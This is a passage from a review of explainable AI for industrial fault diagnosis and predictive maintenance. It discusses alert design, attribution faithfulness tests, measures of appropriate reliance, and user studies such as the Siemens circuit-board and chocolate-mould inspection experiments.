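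Some of the remedies have nothing to do with explanations. Bereiter and Miller recommend changes to plant management as well as to existing and future control systems. For instance, a better-worded alert will not much help technicians who are not allowed to open the repair history.

Woods lists other weaknesses that researchers had observed in people working with machines. Operators fixate on an early assessment and stop considering alternatives. They also reason poorly about counterfactuals, such as whether the vibration would have risen if the impeller had been sound, and may fail to find and combine the right data. Woods asked whether a machine that offers its own solution would broaden the search or make fixation worse. This was before *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reported on technicians who used an expert system to troubleshoot a device.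 In the pump case, a technician who had read "river debris" in an alert might have found it easy to explain away the clean pit.

### How a diagnosis passes between people

*Expert systems in (inter)action* (2000) studies the use of expert systems to diagnose faults in document machines over the telephone. The caller can see the machine, and the person at the other end has the software. The chapter criticises designers who try to put nearly all the knowledge into the program and leave the user to enter data and retrieve answers.

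With that design, a technician cannot report an observation the program did not ask for, such as fresh scrape marks on a guard noticed while answering a question about temperature. Woods cites a proposal for medical programs that would have let doctors enter facts they considered important, even if the program ignored those facts, to make doctors more willing to accept its answers. If a maintenance program did the same, a technician who entered the scrape marks would reasonably but wrongly assume that the diagnosis took them into account. An explanation that lists the observations the system used would prevent this mistake.

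People can give advice badly in the same way. Woods describes research by Alty and Coombs on human advisers, in which the adviser tightly controlled the unsatisfactory sessions, asking for particular facts, thinking about them, and announcing a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. These sessions usually solved a problem, but that alone did not make the advice satisfactory. A diagnostic program that requests readings and returns the name of a part follows much the same pattern.

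Technicians pass on what they know in their own ways. Nickols (2016), in *A Technicians Perspective*, describes expert troubleshooters who put the old part in the new part's box and leave it on top of the equipment, so the next technician can see which part is new and therefore unlikely to cause further trouble. Experts also trade stories about faults they have fixed, and value those that reveal something little known about the components. Nickols argues from this that teaching troubleshooting as a set of procedures does damage. This is a practitioner's view, not a controlled finding, but a system working only from sensor readings does lack the information that the box provides.

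Knowing about an earlier repair can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose a system gives a 60 per cent chance that a pressure sensor is faulty and a 40 per cent chance that its cable is. A technician fits a new sensor, and the symptom remains. If 2 per cent of new sensors are faulty, the chances are now about 3 per cent for the sensor and 97 per cent for the cable. A system with no record of the replacement will still show 60 per cent for the sensor, and the night shift may replace it again.

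Retraining the system on the technician's correction would be too slow to prevent this. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, warns that retraining a complex model can take hours or days. Printing the repair record beside the diagnosis is quicker and lets the next technician discount the sensor even if the software still uses its readings.

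### A poor alert and a better one

Pashami and colleagues list four maintenance tasks that an explanation could improve: locating the problem, judging its severity and consequences, choosing among repair plans, and understanding the cause so that engineers can improve the design. They also argue that a maintenance system's success depends much more on how people respond to its alerts than on how accurate the alerts are. They did not measure this, and people may well stop responding to alerts that are often wrong.

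Together with the difficulties in the field studies, these purposes suggest what an alert should contain. It should give the location of the fault, the first thing to inspect and the tool for doing so, the urgency, the result that would rule the diagnosis out, and anything people have already tried. An alert for the river-water pump might leave out nearly all of this:

> Pump 3: anomaly detected. Probable impeller fault, confidence 87%. Contributions: vibration 0.61, motor current 0.22, discharge pressure 0.17. Inspect pump.

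The repair record, stop limit and bump test date below are invented. A better version could use the measurements from the real case.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis and location | Pump 3, probable damage to the impeller, at the bottom of the pump and under water |
| Urgency | Can probably wait for the outage in three weeks. Measure vibration weekly and stop the pump at 0.90 inches per second |
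| Evidence | Vibration rose from 0.468 to 0.637 in a month and repeats once per turn. The shaft moves more than 16 mils, compared with 3 to 5 before |
| Inspect first | Stop and isolate the pump, then turn the shaft slowly by hand with a dial gauge against it |
| Evidence against | A wobble means that the shaft is bent, which could account for the movement. The impeller may still be damaged |
| Would rule it out | Divers find the impeller in place and its blades undamaged |
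| Other causes | Resonance, if the mounting has loosened since the bump test on 10 March |
| Already tried | New vibration sensor on 12 March, reading unchanged |

The poor alert calls for an inspection of a pump whose suspect part is in a river, and its contribution scores and confidence figure don't help the technician choose a first step. The better alert starts with a test that needs only a short stop and a dial gauge, before anyone pays for divers. It also separates evidence that only weakens the diagnosis from evidence that would rule it out.

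The urgency is the least certain item because it is based on a straight line through two readings, and damage can accelerate. If vibration kept rising by 0.169 a month, it would reach about 0.75 by the outage, well below the limit. The weekly measurements give the plant a chance to find out early if that forecast is wrong.

The table is also too long for an operator with other alarms to deal with. Its first two rows are enough to decide whether to keep the pump running, and a technician can open the rest before going out to the machine.

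### Control room, workshop and engineering office

The guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, which had 15 partners and studied eight industrial uses of AI, describes the goals of people in different jobs. A control room operator wants to keep the process stable, hold quality above a threshold and make adjustments early. A vibration analyst wants to reduce downtime, plan maintenance better and help operators understand possible incidents. The analyst has trouble choosing alarm limits and finding the source of an anomaly.

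The next table applies these roles to a diagnosis and adds the workshop, whose needs come from the field studies of troubleshooting.

| | Control room | Workshop | Engineering office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can the plant keep running safely? | Which part should we test or open first? | Why did this happen, and will it happen elsewhere? |
| Most useful evidence | Current trends and the time left to act | Location, test, tool and recent repairs | Waveforms, past cases and the alarm's record of false alerts |
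| Typical decision | Continue, reduce load or stop | Repair, replace or put back | Change the alarm limit, the schedule or the design |

Planning the repair involves more people. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a wind turbine, where a repair depends on spare parts, transport to the site, available staff and suitable weather. A planner needs to know which part to order and how long the turbine can safely wait for calm weather, but does not need the vibration spectrum. If the diagnosis leaves two parts as possible causes, the planner may want to send both on the same boat.

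The guidebook's user trials support giving operators measurements they recognise. One dashboard predicted how a flotation process, which uses bubbles to separate minerals from crushed ore, would behave. Operators found sensor plots more useful than a list of forecasting models. Some understood the shaded uncertainty bands better than others. Comparisons with past situations could help, but became confusing when the dashboard drew old trends over current ones. These were forecasting tools, so the results may not apply to every diagnostic display, but an operator reading a fault alert has to relate it to the same kinds of sensor trend.

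Operators also tended to think about causes, whereas feature-importance scores often reflect correlations. Suppose a blocked strainer starves a pump, and both the flow and the motor current fall. A classifier may give the current a higher score because it is the less noisy signal. An operator who reads the scores as causes would look for an electrical fault. Explaining that the blockage reduces the flow, which in turn reduces the load on the motor, would direct the operator to the strainer. The operator could then check the diagnosis by measuring the pressure drop across the strainer, which should be unusually high if it is blocked.

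An explanation should include both the expected effect of an adjustment and when that effect should appear. In the digester of a pulp mill, where wood chips cook to release their fibres, an adjustment can take several hours to have a visible effect. An operator who changes a setting to test a diagnosis and sees no change after twenty minutes might wrongly reject the diagnosis.

Operators can compare an explanation directly with what the plant is doing if it appears within the process display. Putting it on a separate screen makes them less likely to confuse it with the process itself, but divides their attention. The EXPLAIN Project also found that designers regard the model and the software that explains it as separate, while operators often do not. An operator who notices a mistake in the explanation may therefore reject a sound diagnosis.

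### Evidence during an alarm flood

Operators often have to diagnose a fault while keeping the plant running. In *Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations*, Johannesen, Cook and Woods studied a similar problem among anaesthetists during brain surgery. They looked at how team members kept one another informed of the patient's condition and the progress of the diagnosis, and compared this with an AI system that provides diagnoses and explanations. A colleague who has followed events from the start can understand the latest finding from a few words, but someone who first hears about the problem when the diagnosis arrives needs the whole story, probably at the worst time to read it.

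In a plant, one fault can set off many alarms at once. If 30 alarms arrive within five minutes and each explanation takes 20 seconds to read, reading them all takes ten minutes. The operator also has to work out which alarms belong together, so shorter sentences would not solve the problem.

NASA's research on fault management addressed how to design the whole exchange between person and program. *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991) evaluates fault-management systems within the agency and recommends how to design them and their displays. A related paper, *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management* (Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery, 1992), treats the person as one subsystem of a larger system. Designers should establish what information the person and the program need from each other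 before designing the screens and controls.

Information has to flow both ways between the operator and the diagnostic program. If an operator reduces the load on a vibrating pump and the vibration falls, a program with no record of the load change may treat the drop as evidence that the fault has gone. The operator may not know that the program has already ruled out resonance. A shared display could show the load change on the vibration plot and mark resonance as ruled out, with the test that ruled it out, so that neither would need a written explanation afterwards.

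*Visualization of dynamic processes* describes a display for a NASA thermal control system that is organised by function. Its developers thought this structure could be used to present information from the diagnostic program that users would otherwise not see. In a cooling system, for example, the functions might be collecting heat, carrying it away and releasing it. If a pump stopped, the display could show that the system was no longer carrying heat away and group the resulting temperature alarms under that function.

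Grouping could reduce the 30 alarms to a list an operator can use. If 27 follow from the lost flow, the display should show the other three as prominently as that group, because they may come from a second fault.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses *display transparency* to mean the real-time understanding that a display provides, and treats it as one of two related components of AI transparency. A transparent display is useful even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, an operator who can see that flow has been falling for four minutes while the valve has not moved can use that information whether the program diagnoses a fault in the pump or the strainer. Woods similarly recommends treating an automated monitor's output as evidence or testimony rather than as a solution to accept or reject.

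According to Woods, the main influences on how well an operator and an automated monitor perform together include the operator's workload and how the operator divides attention. An alarm limit that works well on a quiet night may produce more alerts during a start-up than anyone can check.

### False alerts and parts that test healthy

A useful explanation can reduce the time wasted on false alerts without making the system more accurate. Suppose a workshop receives 100 alerts, of which 40 are false, and removing a part takes four hours. Acting on every alert wastes 160 hours. If the explanation suggests a 15-minute check for each alert, and the checks clear 30 of the false ones, the workshop spends 25 hours on checks and 40 on the remaining unnecessary removals, saving 95 hours. But if the checks also wrongly cleared three of the 60 genuine alerts, the workshop would have to weigh the time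 saved against three missed failures.

Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported in 2026 that aircraft maintenance firms were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

A removed part may pass its workshop test even though the alert was correct. The part may fail only when hot or under load, and the test bench may not reproduce those conditions. In a hypothetical set of 100 removals, the diagnosis is right in 80 cases, and the bench test detects 70 per cent of real faults and never fails a healthy part. Of the 44 parts that pass, 24 are faulty.

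| | Part fails the test | Part passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 56 | 24 |
| Diagnosis wrong | 0 | 20 |

Of the 44 parts that pass, 24 are faulty. Technicians who judged the system by the bench results alone would put its accuracy at 56 per cent when it is 80, and would risk returning those faulty parts to the stores.

Knowing whether the symptom went away after the replacement would help them. Suppose replacing a faulty part cures the symptom 95 per cent of the time, while replacing a healthy one appears to cure it 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because somebody reseated a loose connector. Among the parts that passed the test, the symptom would go away after about 27 replacements, and 23 of the parts removed would be faulty. It would remain after the other 17, and only about one of those parts would be faulty. The alert should therefore record the temperature, load and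 speed at which the symptom appeared, so that the workshop can try to reproduce those conditions. The repair record should later show whether the symptom returned.

Technicians can also lose trust for reasons that no explanation will fix. If they have spent a month removing healthy valves in response to alerts, they have good reason to doubt the next valve alert, however well written it is. Woods criticised designers who blamed users for rejecting the machine's answers, since these refusals often resulted from a poorly designed relationship between the person and the machine. The EXPLAIN Project concluded that explanations can help people adjust their trust, but that trust also depends on control over the system, reliable predictions and whether the system remains useful in daily work.

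A record of past results on the same machine would let technicians base that doubt on evidence, but the record can go out of date. The National Academies warn that people will find it harder to keep an accurate understanding of AI systems that learn and change over time. If a developer retrains the valve classifier, its earlier false alerts and successes may no longer indicate how reliable it is. The display should mark the date of the change and count results before and after it separately.

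### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The EXPLAIN Project considers many of these requirements relevant to industrial uses that involve safety, and its guidebook quotes two articles. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that human oversight be effective and that people be able "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account the interpretation tools available.

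The quoted passages set a goal for the reader's understanding but do not name a method, such as SHAP or a saliency map. A developer could not safely assume that adding a contribution plot to every alert would be enough. Suppose a high-risk system advised an operator to keep a cooling pump running. If the operator could not connect the system's scores to a part or a physical condition, it would be hard to argue that they could interpret the advice correctly. A labelled sensor trend shown with its normal range might meet the goal better.

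## How the quality of an explanation is measured

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interpret a system's output correctly, and a developer has to measure this to show it. Researchers measure explanations in three ways. Faithfulness tests compare the explanation with what the system did. Questionnaires and expert ratings record whether readers understand the explanation and like it. Decision experiments test whether people make better decisions with it. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

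### Deletion and insertion tests

If an attribution is faithful, destroying the inputs with the highest scores should change the system's output the most. A deletion test checks this in four steps:

1. Rank the inputs by their scores.
2. Replace the top input with an uninformative value, such as zero or the average for a healthy machine.
3. Run the system again and record the probability it now gives to its original diagnosis.
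4. Replace the next input as well, and continue down the ranking.

An insertion test starts with uninformative values everywhere and restores the real ones, starting with the highest-ranked input. If the attribution is good, the predicted probability falls quickly in a deletion test and rises quickly in an insertion test.

Damage almost anywhere in the input might lower the probability, so the result needs a comparison. For their circuit breakers, Hsu and colleagues compared deletion guided by the attribution with deletion of randomly chosen points. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a stricter comparison, which is to delete the inputs again in the opposite order. The degradation score is the average gap between the two results:

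DS = (1/m) Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ)

Here m is the number of steps, Lᵢ is the probability after replacing the i least important inputs, and Mᵢ is the probability after replacing the i most important. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the inputs ranked least important affected the probability more than those ranked most important.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a 90 per cent probability that a pump is faulty. The attribution ranks vibration first, then bearing temperature, motor current and discharge pressure.

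| Inputs replaced | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| One | 40% | 88% |
| Two | 20% | 80% |
| Three | 12% | 55% |
| All four | 10% | 10% |

The gaps are 48, 60, 43 and 0 points, so the score is about 0.38.

The result depends on the replacement value. If the classifier has learned that a flat vibration signal means a healthy pump, replacing part of a faulty recording with zeros pushes the output towards "healthy", but doing the same to a healthy recording only confirms the diagnosis, however good the attribution is. Baer and colleagues found such differences between classes in four public time-series datasets, two of them recordings of engine noise. The replacement values that worked best on average often produced the largest differences, so an average over all diagnoses can hide the test's failure on a particular fault.

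Methods can also rank differently on the deletion and insertion tests. In *TimeREISE* (2022), methods that blank out whole stretches of a time series did better on deletion, and gradient-based methods did better on insertion. A developer can therefore make either kind of method look more faithful by reporting only the test it does better on.

### When sensors move together

Deletion tests are least reliable on data from industrial plants, where many sensors rise and fall together. Suppose two thermometers sit on the same bearing, and a classifier reports overheating if either reads high. Replacing the first reading with a normal one leaves the output unchanged, because the second still reads high. The test would count the first thermometer as unimportant, although the classifier uses it.

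The opposite error can also occur, when the probability falls only because the altered input is strange. For example, the training data may never have included one hot and one normal reading on the same bearing, so the classifier's response to that pair could be almost anything. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested this problem on images for which the correct attribution was known, and found that deletion and insertion scores agreed poorly with it when the altered images were unlike the training data.

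One remedy is to replace the readings of linked sensors together, using values from a healthy machine at the same load. This keeps the input realistic, but the test then applies only to the group, so it can't show whether the attribution to a particular thermometer is correct.

### Agreement with known physics

Another approach is to compare the attribution with what an engineer would expect. Chen and colleagues, who built the classifier that estimates a bearing's fault frequency, point out that there is no theoretical value to compare an attribution map with, so an expert usually has to judge it by eye. For bearings, Decker and colleagues instead calculated how much of the attribution fell near the expected fault frequencies.

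Simulated signals allow a more complete check because researchers know which components belong to each fault. In the simulations for CS-SHAP, Chen and colleagues built each signal from a component that all machine states shared and, for the two faulty states, a component unique to that fault. A correct attribution should give the shared component no credit and count the first fault's component in favour of that fault and against the other states. The methods based on SHAP reproduced this pattern. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) notes that for the Case Western bearing recordings, researchers must first work out which features of the signal belong to each fault.

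On real data, a heat map may agree poorly with physics either because it does not accurately show what the classifier used or because the classifier used the wrong evidence. The networks that had learned features of their test bench rather than of the fault would have scored badly even though their heat maps were accurate.

Because sensor channels are linked, damage at one end of a motor can produce the same 107 Hz peak in the sensors at both ends. An attribution that highlights this peak at the undamaged end matches the formula for the fault frequency, but it could lead a technician to inspect the wrong bearing. The comparison therefore has to include how strong the peak should be at each sensor.

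### Satisfaction, trust and expert ratings

Questionnaires usually consist of statements that readers rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) used eight statements to measure satisfaction, including one on whether the maps were useful for evaluating the classifier. Three more measured trust in the maps, such as whether the reader would trust them completely. Such scales are easy to use and can show when readers find a display confusing, but they measure only how well people feel they understand it.

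Kares and colleagues compared this feeling with how well people performed. They gave each of 166 information technology graduates one of three kinds of saliency map for an image classifier. Over 12 rounds, the participants estimated how accurate the classifier was on each type of image. The researchers also ran seven automated tests on the maps.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
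| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, but Guided Backpropagation scored highest on four of the seven automated tests, so the best map depended on the kind of measure used. Within the LIME group, better insertion scores were associated with worse accuracy estimates.

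Readers can also rate an explanation highly and still make a worse decision. A fluent argument for the wrong part feels as clear as one for the right part, and the reader has no reason to rate it lower until the repair fails. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who scored higher on a scale of trust and willingness to rely followed the AI's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.43. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to score lower. Doubt may lead people to look at the evidence, or looking at it may make them doubtful. If looking at the evidence causes doubt, an explanation that prompted technicians to check the waveform could lower their trust scores while improving their decisions.

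Experts can catch physics errors that other readers miss, though the experts who rated the explanations in *DiagnosticIQ* did not agree closely. Experts who know that a diagnosis is right may also be lenient about the reasons given for it. Researchers can check for this by mixing in explanations of wrong diagnoses without labeling them as wrong. If these score as well as the others, the ratings probably reflect the writing more than the reasoning.

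### The Dresden experiments

*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people and a neural network find the same explanations informative. The researchers took 60 photographs, hid all but 5 per cent of each, and chose the visible part in four ways. Two methods relied on earlier participants, either by tracking where they looked or by having them draw around the relevant area. The other two used saliency maps of a network trained to classify scenes, one from Grad-CAM and one from XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image.

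In the first experiment, 24 people saw a label, such as "desert", followed by a fragment of a photograph, and decided whether the two matched. Many wrong labels were easy to reject, since a fragment of an office looks nothing like a desert. The second experiment, with 24 new participants, therefore always took the wrong label from the most similar category, such as "wheat field" for a desert. The researchers then gave the same fragments to the network and counted how often the right category was among its top five guesses. The table gives people's errors in the second experiment and the network's successes out of 20 images.

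| How the researchers chose the area | Objects: people / network | Indoor scenes: people / network | Landscapes: people / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0% / 7 | 6.2% / 0 | 12.9% / 1 |
| What people drew around | 4.2% / 16 | 9.0% / 0 | 10.4% / 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% / 6 | 6.0% / 0 | 15.0% / 3 |
| XRAI | 7.5% / 10 | 16.2% / 0 | 19.4% / 0 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the network largely agreed about the two saliency methods. Both did better with XRAI for objects and with Grad-CAM for landscapes. The agreement on landscapes is weak evidence, however, because it rests on three successes against none. The network also could not recognise any indoor scene from such a small area. When the researchers uncovered at least a quarter of each indoor image, the network did best with XRAI, which had given people the most trouble on indoor scenes. The researchers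 did not test people on the larger areas.

People made almost the same number of errors with both kinds of areas that people had chosen, but the network recognised 7 images from the eye-tracking areas and 16 from the other kind. The researchers suspect that the scattered blobs produced by eye tracking made the images harder for the network to recognise, which would make this another test that depends on unfamiliar inputs.

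The network also recognised more objects from the areas people drew than from those highlighted by either map of its own reasoning. A test that keeps only the highlighted area would therefore have ranked the drawings above Grad-CAM as explanations of the network, although the people who drew them were not describing the network. Such a test measures how much useful information an area contains, which is not quite the same as faithfulness.

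In a third experiment, 32 of the participants rated how well each fragment showed its category, and their ratings broadly matched the error rates. XRAI scored higher than Grad-CAM for objects (8.6 against 6.7 out of 10) but lower for indoor scenes (4.5 against 7.2). But the participants saw the correct label beside every fragment. An operator does not know whether the diagnosis is correct, so ratings may be a much poorer guide in a control room.

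The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say whether saliency maps help people, because they had no condition without them.

### Accuracy, time and switching

The most direct measures of a decision are accuracy (the share of final decisions that are right) and the time each decision takes. Some experiments also count how often people agree with the system or switch to its answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both counts, but neither depends on whether the advice was right.

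Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate good switches from bad ones. The person first decides alone, then sees the system's answer, then decides again. This gives two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
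- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Both leave out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference. Signal detection also separates responses to right and wrong advice, but it does not need a first decision.

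Suppose technicians diagnose 100 faults. Before they see the system's diagnosis, they are right in 60 cases, and the system is right in 80. Both are right in 50 cases, only the technicians in 10, only the system in 30, and neither in 10. The table compares three ways of showing the system's diagnosis, assuming that technicians never change an answer that matches the system's and never correct a case that both got wrong.

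| Condition | RAIR | RSR | Right in the end | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician alone | | | 60 | 10 |
| System alone | | | 80 | |
| Diagnosis without explanation | 15 of 30 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 72 | 11 |
| Persuasive explanation | 24 of 30 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 76 | 11 |
| Checkable explanation | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 82 | 14 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy from 72% to 76%, but it also leads technicians to abandon most of their correct answers when the system is wrong. Compared with no explanation, the checkable explanation adds three minutes per case, or five hours over 100 cases, and produces ten more correct diagnoses. Each additional correct diagnosis therefore takes half an hour, which is worthwhile if a wrong diagnosis leads to four hours of unnecessary work.

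Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the classifier raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR fell slightly, from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent. Average trust was almost the same, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change in behaviour.

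Other experiments show why both measures are necessary. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept right advice than those based on features. But people who saw examples were also less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people did not override wrong advice more often with explanations (37.7 per cent of cases) than without them (40.0 per cent).

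Fault diagnosis usually has more than two possible answers, so the technician and the system can disagree and both be wrong. For example, a technician who first suspects the bearing may switch to the system's diagnosis of a bent shaft when the real fault is a loose mounting. Neither measure counts this switch, though it can lead to an unnecessary repair. A maintenance study should therefore report these cases separately.

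### What to compare an explanation with

A study of explanations needs results for the person alone, the system alone, and the person with the diagnosis but no explanation. If any of these is missing, a reader could draw a false conclusion from the invented figures.

We need the figure for technicians alone to tell whether the system helped them. In the hotel experiment, people who saw advice without an explanation became slightly less accurate, falling from 55.5 per cent to 53.9. We also need the figure for the system alone, because the persuasive explanation seems successful when it raises technicians' right answers from 60 to 76, but the plant would have had 80 by following the system every time.

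Of the 22 extra right answers with the checkable explanation, 12 come from showing the diagnosis and only 10 from explaining it. Without the diagnosis-only condition, all 22 would seem to come from the explanation.

A fourth condition, with a meaningless explanation such as random highlighting, can show whether the explanation's content matters. Müller and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people classified images equally well whether the maps shown with them highlighted relevant or irrelevant areas. If technicians do as well with random bars beside a diagnosis as with bars showing real contributions, they are probably responding to the presence of a chart rather than its content.

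### Participants, faults and time

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty used members of the public or other novices, and seven simulated the AI. Novices such as students can show whether a chart is readable, but they lack a technician's years of experience with a particular pump, so they may miss errors the technician would catch or accept an explanation the technician would find too basic.

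The choice of test faults involves a different compromise, between reliable labels and realism. Hsu and colleagues created faults in a circuit breaker by changing the spring tension by 10 per cent and thinning the damper oil, so they knew the correct diagnosis for every recording. Natural wear may look different from these faults. Cases from a plant are more realistic, but their labels may be wrong if a workshop replaced a healthy part. Closed cases in which somebody dismantled the machine and confirmed the fault are a good compromise, though they exclude faults that nobody found.

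Changing the share of wrong diagnoses in a test can reverse its result. The classifier in the hotel experiment was 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. In the invented example, the persuasive explanation helped technicians at the original error rate. If the system were wrong half the time, and technicians still started with the right answer in 60 per cent of cases and switched at the same rates, they would end with 52 right answers with that explanation and 61 without one.

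An experiment with a realistic share of wrong diagnoses must be much larger. If a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, researchers need about 2,000 diagnoses to observe 100 wrong ones. They can instead include extra errors and adjust the results to the system's real error rate in the plant, but participants who notice many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

Twenty of the 22 experiments asked people for a decision before showing the advice, because the switching measures require it. This also changes the task, since an operator in a plant usually sees the alert first and may never form an independent opinion. The experiments may therefore make people look more independent than they would be at work. Researchers could check this by adding a group that sees the diagnosis from the start.

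A single session cannot show what happens after months of use. Technicians gradually learn from repairs which diagnoses were right. They might discover where the system is weak or stop reading the explanations. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time.

### How often researchers test with users

Most research on explanations involves no users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a keyword search of 18,254 papers from all fields. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those (0.7 per cent of the total) included one. The real share may be somewhat higher, because the search misses studies that describe their participants in other words.

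Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) reviewed 102 papers on maintenance in a second survey titled *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*. They do not give a percentage for user tests, but they conclude that human involvement is lacking and that researchers have paid far less attention to evaluating explanations than algorithms. Their search dates from June 2023, so it misses the recent systems that use language models.

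The user tests described here mostly collected opinions. Experts commented favourably on fault trees for domestic heaters, and online workers answered questions about a system that diagnoses faults from trouble codes. In a study of water pumps, 80 per cent of respondents agreed that they trusted the system, but that figure does not measure whether they could tell its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones.

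## What experiments with operators and technicians have found

In most experiments on fault detection systems with explanations, participants try to spot a visible defect in a product. In only a few do they work out why a machine is malfunctioning, since that requires cases with a known cause and participants who understand the machine. The two most detailed inspection studies seem to contradict each other on whether highlighting the suspected defect helps.

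### Circuit boards at Siemens

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested heatmaps with workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 images of circuit boards as faultless or defective, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Twenty-eight of the boards had missing, wrong or faulty components. An AI program gave every image a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps showing where each board differed from a faultless one. The 48 workers in the final sample had nearly 14 years' experience on average.

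The task was detection. Workers decided whether a board was defective, but not what had gone wrong on the production line.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | AI without a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | |

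Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of good boards that they approved. Senoner and colleagues report that the median error rate was five-fold lower with heatmaps, while the average error rate fell about three-fold, from 11.4 to 3.7 per cent.

The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only about five of the 200 images, with two missed defects and three false alarms. The published percentages also imply that 26 workers had heatmaps and 22 did not. Workers with heatmaps therefore accepted about 4 of 130 wrong verdicts, and workers without them accepted about 15 of 110. The difference is clear, but it comes entirely from the same five images, and another kind of mistake might have been harder to catch.

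The heatmaps raised the workers' sensitivity, a signal detection measure of how well they told the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones, from about 2.6 to 4.1. They hardly changed the workers' criterion, which measures how readily they accepted a verdict.

The largest practical benefit of heatmaps may be that workers reject fewer good boards. The averages imply that workers wrongly rejected 4.8 per cent of good boards without heatmaps and 0.4 per cent with them. In a batch of 10,000 boards with 100 defective ones, workers without heatmaps would find 82 defects and scrap about 475 good boards, while workers with heatmaps would find 93 defects and scrap about 40 good boards. This assumes that people behave the same way when defects are rare, and Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects were more common in the test than in daily work.

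The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. This AI was wrong on about one image in ten. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, but for a different reason than in the earlier experiment. The radiologists followed right verdicts more often (82.1 per cent of the time, up from 72.4) and overruled wrong ones less often (50.8 per cent, down from 57.7). Their sensitivity to whether a verdict was right rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9, so most of the change came from agreeing with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was usually right. A faint shadow on an X-ray may stay ambiguous even when a heatmap marks it, whereas a missing component is obvious once somebody looks at the right spot.

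### Chocolate bars and misplaced highlights

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments on a similar task, each with 30 people from a university participant pool. Participants looked at pictures of a chocolate mould holding 81 bars, at most one of which was faulty. Before each picture, they saw the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay", and then had five seconds to decide for themselves. In one half of the experiment, a red box also marked the suspected fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

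The researchers simulated the AI by writing its verdicts and placing the boxes by hand, to control how often each kind of mistake occurred. The verdict was right for 80 per cent of the pictures. In an eighth of these correct cases, the mould was faulty but the box was around a bar that had no fault. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, and the second used only fractures, which had been the hardest to see. The table gives the share of wrong decisions.

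| Situation | Share of pictures | First experiment: verdict only / with box | Second experiment: verdict only / with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present, box on the fault | 47% | 19.3% / 5.0% | 32.7% / 1.9% |
| Fault present, box on a sound bar | 10% | 17.2% / 27.4% | 29.3% / 54.1% |
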